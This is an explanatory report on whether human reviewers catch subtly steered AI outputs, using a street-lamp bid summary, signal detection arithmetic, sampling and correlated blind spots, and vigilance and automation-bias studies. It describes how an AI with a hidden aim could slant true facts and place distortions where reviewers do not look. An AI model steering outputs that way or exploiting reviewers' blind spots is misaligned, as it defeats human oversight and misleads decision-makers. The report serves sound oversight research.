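# Whether human reviewers can catch subtly steered AI outputs under realistic workloads

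## What counts as a steered output and how detection is measured

Many plans for using AI safely rely on human review, in which a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. This is often the last check before harm is done. Some of the bad outputs that reach a reviewer contain ordinary mistakes, while others are *steered outputs*. A steered output reads like good work, but someone or something has shaped it to move the reader, or the result, toward an end the reader does not know about. There is little direct evidence on how often people catch steered outputs when they have a great many outputs to review.

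Suppose a town wants a firm to maintain its street lamps for five years. Three firms submit bids totalling 180 pages, and an officer asks an AI system for a one-page summary for the committee that awards the contract. According to the summary, Norgate promises to repair any fault within 24 hours, the shortest time of the three. Ellis asks the lowest price, £3.8 million against Norgate's £4.1 million, and has changed owners twice in six years. Tarrant, at £3.9 million, lost a contract in 2023 when a client ended it early. These statements are all true, but the summary omits other facts disclosed in the bids. Norgate paid penalties for late repairs on two of its last four contracts, Ellis backs its 36-hour repair time with a refund, and Tarrant's client ended the contract because the client was closing down. A committee that reads only the summary will lean toward Norgate, but it might well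 not if it read the full bids.

A careful reviewer then checks the page against the bids. The repair time, the prices, the changes of ownership and the lost contract all match, so she approves the page, having met the usual standard of fact-checking. The fault lies in the choice of facts, so checking each sentence does not reveal it. To find it, she would have to read the bids for what the summary omits and then decide which omissions matter, which is most of the work the officer hoped to save.

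*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, lists three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. A sentence-by-sentence check of the lamp summary fails the first condition, because the cues that would reveal the steering are on pages the reviewer has no particular reason to open.

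An *honest error* is a mistake that serves no hidden end. If the system had misread a digit and put Ellis's price at £4.8 million, that would be an honest error, and the reviewer would catch it the moment she looked up the price. Not all honest errors are so easy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research with contributions from over 100 experts, warn that AI systems can introduce subtle errors through hallucination, the fluent production of false content. Still, honest errors have no reason to line up. Over a hundred summaries, misread digits should hurt Norgate about as often as they help it, while steering pushes the same way whenever it occurs. (The contrast is a rough one. A system may have a consistent quirk, such as a preference for the longest bid, that serves nobody's purpose.)

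Steering differs from honest error in the purpose behind the output, which a reviewer cannot see in the text. The lamp summary could come from a system that a supplier had tampered with, one whose training had left it with an aim of its own, or one that simply summarises badly. A reviewer with only the page cannot tell which, though she can still send it back without knowing. The difference matters for measuring detection because a system with an aim can put its distortions where the reviewer does not look, while honest errors are not placed to avoid her and are sometimes in plain view. Steering must also be secret to fit the definition. Norgate's own brochure might contain the same sentences, but the committee would discount them because everyone knows a brochure is meant to sell.

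### Roles, rates and biases

A *reviewer* is a person whose task is to check outputs and accept, correct or reject them, while a *user* only relies on them. The committee members are users of the lamp summary, and the woman with the bids open beside her is a reviewer. Gaube and colleagues similarly define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to particular people and train them for. They add that one person can hold both roles, as when a radiologist relies on a diagnostic program and also corrects it. Much of the research described below doesn't clearly separate the two roles, and a finding about people who never had the job of checking is weak evidence about people who did.

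Suppose the town's purchasing office reviews 200 AI summaries in a year and ten of them are steered. *Prevalence*, the share of all items that are steered, is then 5%. If the reviewer flags six of the ten and misses four, her *hit rate* is 60%. If she also flags 19 of the 190 sound summaries, her *false-alarm rate* is 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Gaube and colleagues apply signal detection theory to the monitoring of AI. The theory uses both rates to calculate *discrimination*, which is how well the reviewer can tell steered items from sound ones, and a *criterion*, which is how much evidence she requires before flagging an item.

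All of these figures require knowing which items were bad, and in live work usually nobody does. Researchers therefore place known bad items, called *planted items*, among the others. This method works much better for wrong digits than for slanted emphasis, because two experts may disagree about whether a summary is fair.

Several well-known weaknesses lower the hit rate. The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection over a monitoring session, as when a guard watching camera screens misses more in the second hour than in the first. *Complacency* means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants, as when a cook stops looking in the oven because the timer has never failed. *Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, which leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, such as following a navigation system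 into a closed road. An *omission error* is missing something the machine failed to flag, as when a driver overlooks a new speed limit because the dashboard did not display it.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both errors in one experiment. In it, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree worked through nine invented patient cases, prescribing from lists that each contained one medicine the patient must not receive. The students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases without alert software and in 8.3% when the software correctly flagged it. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one, omission errors rose to 77.8%. The students also withheld the safe medicine in 64.3% of these cases, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The researchers had warned them that the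 alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check in the on-screen drug reference.

The 49.1% figure means that even without machine help, people with relevant training missed about half of the errors in a task where every case contained one.

### What makes a workload realistic

Laboratory tasks tend to be short, and participants know they are being watched. Reviewers at work have many items to check and little time for each. Few of the items are bad, so the right answer is usually to approve. Reviewers also get little feedback. If the lamp summary gets through, the town may learn about Norgate's repairs two winters later, and nobody will trace the decision back to a page that the reviewer passed in ten minutes. Reviewers usually have other duties too, which may be the ones their managers evaluate.

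Research on automation suggests that these conditions matter. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that clinicians who work with imperfect decision software are least likely to catch an error when the software has generally been reliable, they have several tasks in hand, and their shift is nearly over. These conditions are common in ordinary work. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly rather than engaging with it.

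The evidence is mixed. Lyell and colleagues interrupted some of their students mid-case and also gave them longer, denser cases, and neither change significantly affected automation bias. A single interruption is much less demanding than a full working day, but the result is a reason not to assume that every kind of pressure lowers detection, or lowers it by the same amount.

### Why the question matters now

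The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust such output automatically or too much. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Organisations that deploy high-risk systems also have duties. A hospital, for example, must designate qualified staff to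 supervise each system, according to the compliance guide *The EU AI Act*.

None of this is binding yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for systems covered by existing EU product legislation. Its stated reasons include delays to the technical standards that providers were waiting for.

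The delay leaves time to ask whether the duty can do what its drafters want. Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate for overseers. On automation bias it requires awareness, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, and the students in the prescribing experiment showed the bias despite a plain warning. The article's other requirements, on interfaces and the power to override, may help more. Yet its language of "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" fits a system that fails visibly, whereas the lamp summary contains no visible anomaly.

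Bengio and colleagues report that the bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since their previous edition in January 2025. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. The effect of effort matters here because reviewers with a heavy workload have less effort to give each correction. Bengio and colleagues also note that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for the result, so no single figure will describe human reviewers in general. Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight produces an illusion of control when an organisation makes someone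 responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

### What most studies test instead

Very few experiments give steered outputs to people whose job is to catch them. Most use unintentional or planted errors, or study users who weren't asked to review anything.

A recent medical experiment has both limits. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They told participants that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation. Over four blocks of ten recordings, its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to zero. Afterwards, 12.5% of participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5% did so when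 the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The errors were not designed to steer diagnoses toward any goal, and participants were not told to monitor the system. The low figures therefore describe what users happen to notice, and an assigned reviewer might do better. However, a system built to steer diagnoses would be unlikely to give ten wrong answers in a row, and Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, time pressure and competing demands to make detection harder in a real clinic.

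*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) came closer to a reviewing task. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. The proposal was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers only had to count. When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the label said the proposal came from an algorithm than if it said a colleague. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. This suggests that a machine's distortions may survive review more easily in one direction than in the other. But because each teacher judged only one item and every proposed mark was wrong, the study can't measure a false-alarm rate or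 show how well reviewers do on their fiftieth item of the day.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment even closer to steering, in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot. Both the opinions in their texts and the opinions they held shifted toward those the chatbot suggested. However, the study measured influence on users, which is only indirect evidence about detection because a reviewer may notice a slant and still be swayed by it, or miss it and not be swayed.

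Detection rates for planted errors are probably a ceiling on detection rates for steered outputs, because people who overlook mistakes they could check by counting to five should do no better with a page of true but slanted sentences. This is an inference, however, and a reviewer warned specifically about slant may read very differently from one looking for wrong numbers.

The evidence has to come from several neighbouring fields, each covering part of the problem. Detection theory predicts how misses and false alarms change as the number of outputs grows. Laboratory experiments show how attention drifts when people monitor a reliable machine. Studies of baggage and cancer screening add professionals, real stakes and very rare targets, although tumours are not deliberately hidden. Other experiments give professionals wrong or slanted machine advice, and in a smaller group an AI system tried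 to steer or mislead people. Audits of content moderators and journal referees, and workplace records of people reviewing AI output, show how reviewers perform at their normal pace. Trials of new review routines and of machine help for reviewers test what might raise the hit rate.

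## What the arithmetic predicts as outputs multiply

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise, and psychologists soon applied it to human judgement. It starts from the fact that evidence is usually ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, a disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40, and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A doctor who measures 25 cannot be sure whether the eye is diseased, so she has to choose a cut-off and treat every eye above it as diseased. A lower cut-off catches more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones.

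A reviewer of AI summaries has no pressure gauge, but she does form an impression of how suspicious each page is, perhaps from an odd emphasis or a missing comparison. Steered pages should seem more suspicious on average than sound ones, with a good deal of overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and the criterion is the point above which she flags. Researchers cannot see the curves, but they can work out the distance from the two error rates:

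d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. For the other, these rates are 98% and 50%. The first has more right answers overall, 84% against 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0, which means that their memories are equally good and the second person says "yes" more readily.

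The same tools show what reviewers of AI outputs can expect when the outputs are numerous and steering is rare.

### Two steered outputs in 2,000

Suppose a national purchasing agency has an AI system that writes 2,000 one-page bid summaries a day. Two of each day's summaries are steered the way the lamp summary was, so prevalence is 0.1%. The reviewers have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. On an average day they catch 1.2 steered summaries and wrongly flag 100 sound ones, so about one flag in 84 is correct.

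The agency might ask its reviewers to be stricter about what they flag. If they cut their false-alarm rate to 1% without getting better at telling steered summaries from unsteered ones, their hit rate falls to about 33%. About one flag in 31 is now correct, but two-thirds of the steered summaries get through. The table shows four settings of the criterion for the same reviewers. Its last column shows how many times worse than a false alarm a miss would have to be for each setting to be the best choice.

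| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Flags a day | Steered outputs caught a day | Flags that are right | Cost of a miss that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 101 | 1.2 | 1 in 84 | 267 |
| 2% | 44% | 41 | 0.9 | 1 in 47 | 123 |
| 1% | 33% | 21 | 0.7 | 1 in 31 | 73 |
| 0.1% | 12% | 2 | 0.2 | 1 in 10 | 17 |

At three minutes a page, reading everything takes 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 13 people. A colleague must then settle each flag, and if that takes half an hour with the original bids, the most lenient setting adds another 50 hours.

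*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the same arithmetic to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be right, and Axelsson expected that no one would care when the alarm went off, though he had no measurements of security staff to support this. The share of alarms that are right is below 2% at the agency's most lenient setting and only slightly above it at the 1% setting.

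With a 60% hit rate, the agency's reviewers would need a false-alarm rate of 0.06% for half their flags to be right, which means a d′ of about 3.5. They would have to become much better at telling steered pages from sound ones, because changing their criterion would not change d′.

### Where a rational reviewer sets the bar

Swets and colleagues also give a rule for the best criterion, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given degree of suspicion is for a steered page than for a sound one. A reviewer should flag a page when this ratio exceeds

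((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is prevalence. (The full version adds to each cost the benefit of the correct decision that the error displaces.)

Suppose that a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. In the town purchasing office described earlier, where 5% of summaries were steered, the threshold is 19/100, or 0.19. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 should then catch 97% of steered pages while flagging 47% of sound ones. In the national agency, the threshold is 999/100, or about 10, and the same reviewer should catch 40% and flag 1.5%. Her skill and the relative cost of a miss are the same, but steering is so rare in the agency that it is rational for her to let most of it through.

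If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 999, and the ideal reviewer catches one steered summary in about 280. Real reviewers are unlikely to set a threshold that high. Swets and colleagues report that thresholds in practice range from about 1/5 to about 5. At a threshold of 5, the agency's reviewers would catch 54% and raise about 72 false alarms a day. The extreme figures also depend on the shape of the bell curves far from their peaks, and Wixted notes that real data often depart from the equal-width assumption. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size, which researchers have measured in baggage and cancer screening.

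People may also adjust to the two parts of the rule unequally. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, cite evidence that people adapt more easily to how common targets are than to how much harm each kind of error does. In the agency, the rarity of targets raises the threshold by a factor of 999, and only the great harm from a miss lowers it. A reviewer who learns that nearly every page is sound, but gives too little weight to the damage from a bad contract, will flag too few pages.

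Subtler steering makes this worse. Lynn and Barrett show that the best criterion, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two curves, equals the natural logarithm of the threshold divided by d′. When bad items are rare, people who find them hard to recognise should therefore be stricter about what they flag than people who find them easy. In a task where 75 people judged whether faces were angry, and few were, those with lower discrimination tended to be stricter. Those whose strictness better suited their ability also earned more points.

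If a miss is 73 times as bad for the agency as a false alarm, the 33% hit rate is optimal. If better-hidden steering then halves d′ to about 1, the optimal hit rate falls below 2%. The steered pages are harder to see, and so few suspicious pages are actually steered that flagging them is rarely worthwhile.

Managers who score reviewers on the percentage of correct decisions would reward those who don't read. A reviewer who approves every page without reading it is right 99.9% of the time, while one with a 60% hit rate and 5% false alarms is right only 95% of the time. Hit rates alone are also ambiguous, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out about the vigilance decrement in *Beyond detection rate*. If hits fall from 60% to 33% and false alarms fall from 5% to 1%, the reviewers have become less willing to flag pages. If false alarms stay at 5%, they have become worse at telling steered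 pages from the rest, with a d′ of about 1.2. The first problem calls for different incentives, the second for rest, training or better evidence. When false alarms start near zero, they have no room to fall, and Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that the two causes can't then be told apart.

### Reviewing a sample

Few organisations could spare 100 hours a day, so the obvious economy is to review a random sample. Let f be the fraction of outputs that reviewers read and h their hit rate. A given steered output has a chance fh of being in the sample and drawing a flag, and a chance 1 − fh of escaping. If k steered outputs escape or fail to escape independently of one another, the chance of catching at least one is

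1 − (1 − fh)^k

If reviewers check a tenth of the outputs and catch 33% of the steered ones they check, they have about a 3% chance of catching a single steered output and about a 49% chance of catching at least one of twenty. The agency produces two steered outputs a day, so reviewers have roughly an even chance of at least one catch in ten working days. The chance reaches 95% after 90 steered outputs, or 45 working days.

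Reviewers who read a tenth of the pages spend ten hours a day on it. They could instead read fewer pages more slowly, but only the product of f and h matters in the formula. Doubling the time per page halves f, so it pays only if the hit rate more than doubles. Since no hit rate can exceed 100%, reviewers who start at 33% cannot gain by spending more than about three times as long on each page. (Slower reading might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as fewer false alarms.)

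The formula also counts a flag as a catch, which is optimistic. Over those 45 days the reviewers would flag about three steered summaries and about 90 sound ones. To catch the steering, whoever follows up the flags would still have to recognise at least one of the three as steered.

### Shared blind spots

The formula's weakest assumption is that each steered output has an independent chance of being caught. Suppose half of all steering uses tricks that reviewers never notice, such as omissions that only the full bids would reveal, and reviewers notice the other half 66% of the time. The average hit rate is still 33%. But if an AI system uses the same trick throughout a campaign, either all of its steered outputs are detectable or none are. The chance of catching at least one of twenty steered outputs then drops from 49% to 37%. For 90 outputs, the chance is 50% rather than the 95% the formula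 gives, and further outputs will not raise it.

The same problem makes a second reader less useful. Two independent readers who each miss 67% of steered pages would both miss 45% and catch the other 55%. With the half-and-half blind spot, they would catch only 44%. Ten independent readers would catch 98%, while ten with the blind spot would catch 50%. In general, the chance that two readers both miss a page is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across pages. If some pages are harder than others for both readers, they will therefore miss the same pages more often than independence implies, even if they never speak to each other.

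A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 1% of sound pages, and they rarely flag the same ones, the pair flags about 2%. According to the table, a single reader who relaxes her criterion to 2% false alarms catches 44% of steered pages, the same share as the pair with the shared blind spot, with half the reading. If the two readers tend to flag the same sound pages, the pair compares better because it raises fewer false alarms. Trials of double reading have tested how much a second person adds in practice.

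Programmers found long ago that separately written versions of a program can have correlated failures, though they had hoped the versions would rarely fail together. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) credits Eckhardt and Lee (1985) with the explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone, even when people work separately. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI-written programs to repeat a classic test of whether such failures are independent. They ran 48 programs written to the same missile-defence specification on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of these joint failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

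Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs on average, whereas the agency's reviewers miss most of what they are looking for. The experiment supports the general point that correlation reduces the value of a second check without removing it, though it is weak evidence of how much a second human reader would add.

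Analysts of nuclear power plants can quantify the overlap with THERP, a method published in 1983. It gives the chance that a second action fails after a first has failed as a + (1 − a)k, where k is the second action's usual failure rate and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. For the agency's readers, k is 67%. At the method's "moderate" dependence, a = 1/7, two readers would catch 52% between them. At its "high" dependence, a = 1/2, they would catch 44%, the same as with the half-and-half blind spot. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures a similar loss in software as the share of the expected gain from redundancy that is achieved. For two readers with high dependence, that share is half, because the second reader adds 11 percentage points instead of the 22 expected under independence.

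Nobody knows the right value of *a* for people reviewing AI outputs. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that even the original nuclear values had no documented basis. Their preliminary estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, ranged from 0.20 to 1 across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures, and the same student performed both actions in a pair, so the numbers do not carry over to two separate reviewers. The range is mainly a reason to distrust any plan that assumes *a* is zero.

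A second check adds nothing if it can never disagree with the first. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes a satellite catalogue whose two supposedly separate checks relied on the same file of constants. The checks could not disagree about a satellite's status on any input, so an error in the file passed both. The errors were found when someone went back to the source's own definitions. Two reviewers who read only the AI's summary of the bids are in much the same position with respect to anything it leaves out. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that different AI models reviewing code have partly different blind spots, but have nothing to check the code against without an outside statement of what it should do. By this reasoning, a second reviewer who reads the bids should be worth more than several who don't, though much slower.

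### One harmful output or a long campaign

The purpose of the review determines how much these numbers matter. Suppose the agency fears a single steered summary that would swing a very large contract. If it reviews a random tenth of the outputs, even a perfect reviewer would miss that summary 90% of the time. At a 33% hit rate, the chance of stopping it is about 3%. The agency would do better to review every summary for a large contract and randomly sample the rest, provided it can tell in advance where serious harm could occur.

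A long campaign gives reviewers more chances to catch steering and lets them combine weak evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study of the network problem that Axelsson described, notes that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times as a middle course. Waiting can also help the agency. Suppose that one supplier in 1,000 benefits from steering in every summary that mentions it, and that reviewers work at the lenient setting, flagging 60% of steered summaries and 5% of honest ones. After one flag, the chance that a supplier is the favoured one is 1 in 84. If the next summary about the same supplier is also flagged, the chance rises to about 1 in 8, and after a third flag it is more likely than not. This calculation again assumes independence, but an honest supplier with an unusual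 style of bid could draw three false alarms for the same reason. The agency also continues to sign contracts while it waits for more flags.

Random samples are much better at measuring how common steering is than at catching it. In a year of 250 working days, the agency's system would produce 500 steered summaries. A 10% sample would contain about 50 of them, and reviewers would flag 16 or 17. If the agency knows that its hit rate is 33% and checks each flag properly, it can estimate a prevalence of about 0.1%. With chance variation alone, that estimate would fall within a quarter of the true value in roughly two years out of three. More than 480 steered summaries would still go uncaught.

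A short sample is far less informative. If steering rose fifteenfold, to 30 summaries a day, a perfect reviewer who read 200 pages would still find nothing on one day in twenty. With a 33% hit rate, she would find nothing on more than one day in three. A day with no detections is therefore poor evidence that the system is sound.

The yearly estimate depends on knowing the hit rate, which the agency can learn only from planted items. Two real steered outputs a day would be too few to measure it, even if someone later identified them all, because each day's hit rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. But planted items measure the hit rate only for the kind of steering their creators thought of. If reviewers catch 66% of that kind but never notice another kind that makes up half of real steering, the agency will conclude that steering is half as common as it is.

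## Laboratory experiments on watching a reliable machine

A reviewer's hit rate can fall within a single shift. In laboratory experiments, hit rates decline the longer people watch a machine, and the drop can be large when they also have other work to do and the machine behaves consistently.

The first systematic evidence came from the Second World War, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators could usefully watch a screen. He replaced the radar with a six-inch pointer that moved round a white dial in equal steps, one a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, the pointer skipped a position, and the observer had to report it. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a break in between. In the two-hour sessions, observers missed about 16% of the skips in the first half-hour,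 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Noyes adds that people also responded more slowly as time passed, and that shorter spells, breaks and feedback helped, as did amphetamines for a short time.

### Why detection falls

In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) list several task features that affect the size of the vigilance decrement, including how fast items arrive, how long each stays in view and how much the observer has to remember. Faint targets also matter. When Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang (1983) blurred the digits in a fast-paced detection task, people got worse within minutes at telling targets from non-targets. Someone reviewing AI summaries has a steady supply of pages to read, a slant to detect that may be very faint, and bids to remember while she reads.

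The most widely held explanation for the decline in detection is that attention draws on a limited supply, which continuous watching uses up faster than it recovers. This fits the fact that people find vigilance tasks tiring even when each decision is simple. It also implies that detection falls faster when a task uses memory as well as attention, but two experiments cast doubt on that. In one, Gartenberg and colleagues showed 57 students a pair of letters every two seconds for 40 minutes. About half the students compared the letters with each other, and the rest compared them with a combination they had memorised. Detection fell equally fast in both groups. The memory group did worse only when the researchers counted any response slower than 1.5 seconds as a miss, and even then its decline was no steeper.

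In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026), 30 participants made fewer false alarms when they judged the length of lines from memory than when they compared two lines on the screen. The researchers had expected the opposite. Their simulations suggest that having the remembered length ready before each trial may help.

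A second explanation is that the mind wanders from a dull task. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025), students did a ten-minute detection task online and reported at intervals whether they were thinking about something else. Over time, they got worse at telling targets from non-targets and their minds wandered more, and the two changes tended to occur in the same people. This is a correlation, so mind wandering could be a result of doing badly as well as a cause.

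Resource-control theory holds that the supply of attention stays constant but that people gradually lose the executive control that keeps it on the task, so more of it goes to daydreaming. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues tested this in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022), using data from 589 people who had worked for 33 minutes without a break. They measured control by how much misleading arrows interfered with responses. People's control and the share of targets they detected both declined over time, and detection declined faster among those whose control slipped most. But the correlation between the two declines was only −0.14, and people whose control did not slip still missed more targets as time went on. Loss of control therefore explains at most a small part of the decline in detection.

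People may also weigh the value of staying attentive against that of doing something else. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people watch for targets while steering in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. Different measures of performance began to decline at different times, especially when targets came quickly. They concluded that overload, boredom and this kind of trade-off all contribute. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause of the decrement as a central problem after more than 75 years of research.

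The disagreement affects which remedy to choose. If reviewers run out of a resource, they need rest, but if they drift away from dull work, they may need more varied work or a stronger reason to care. A remedy can work without showing which explanation is right. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) found that feedback helped, but feedback could work by motivating people or by correcting their criterion for reporting a signal.

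### Lost discrimination or a stricter criterion

A hit rate can fall because people become worse at telling targets from non-targets (lost discrimination), because they require more evidence before reporting a target (a stricter criterion), or both. Both happened in Gartenberg and colleagues' experiment. Among students who compared letters on the screen, false alarms fell from 2.0% in the first ten minutes to 1.3% in the last ten. The published averages imply that hits fell from about 88% to 80%, and d′, a measure of discrimination, from about 3.3 to 3.0. The stricter criterion alone would have reduced hits only to about 85%.

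The students may have been right to become stricter. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold was 3 in the practice session, where a quarter of the pairs were targets, and 29 in the main task, where only one pair in 30 was a target. The students' actual threshold moved in the right direction, from about 4 to about 8. Some of what looks like fatigue could therefore be people learning that targets are rare.

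*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the first 75 years of research, describes a way around the problem Skinner and Giesbrecht raised, that false alarms near zero have no room to fall. Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. Most of the other words named everyday objects, which were hard to mistake for targets. For one group, the researchers added names of creatures without four legs, which appeared as often as targets and attracted more false alarms than the objects did. When the researchers analysed only targets and these lures, people became more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart, although discrimination seemed to fall when the analysis included the everyday objects.

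Not every decrement is a change of criterion, since discrimination did fall when the digits were blurred. But many studies cannot be used to distinguish a change of criterion from a loss of discrimination, because researchers have relied heavily on hit rates and response times, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) points out. An organisation that wanted to know why its reviewers were missing more in the afternoon would need to plant lures as well as steered outputs. For bid summaries, a lure could be a fair page with an odd emphasis.

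### Constant and changing reliability

Mackworth's observers did all the detecting themselves, whereas people who supervise automation only have to catch its mistakes. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on this kind of supervision, with 40 people in all. The earlier *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment in more detail.

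In that experiment, 24 adults did three cockpit tasks at once on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer drifted from its normal position. Usually a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer failed to do this, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

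For half of the participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, 14 for some participants and 9 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Everyone worked through four 30-minute sessions. The researchers told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed, but also that they should focus on the joystick and fuel tasks.

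People using automation whose reliability alternated soon caught more than 80% of its failures, while those using automation with constant reliability caught only about a third. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the final session, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group. Both groups had done equally well by hand during training.

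Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, *premature cognitive commitment*. People form a view of a device when they first use it, and that view hardens if the device behaves the same way each time. If its behavior keeps changing, they have a reason to keep checking it.

The automation's reliability made no significant difference. People whose automation missed seven faults in every block were about as inattentive as those whose automation missed two. If they had been dividing their attention sensibly between the three tasks, those with the less reliable automation should have watched the gauges more closely. But each group had only six people, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

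In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. This is the most encouraging result for human review because it suggests that constant reliability does little to impair detection when people have no other task.

Even the better automation failed 12 times an hour, far more often than a good AI system would produce steered output. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested a rarer case, a single failure in a half-hour session. People were less likely to catch the failure if they were doing other tasks as well as monitoring, and more people missed it when it came late in the session than early.

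### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's report on work for NASA, describes experiments that measured omission and commission errors separately. In the first, 80 students tracked a target and watched gauges and a map on a computer screen. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

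Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while those with it missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and almost a quarter followed all six. Overestimating the aid does not explain this, since on average they thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

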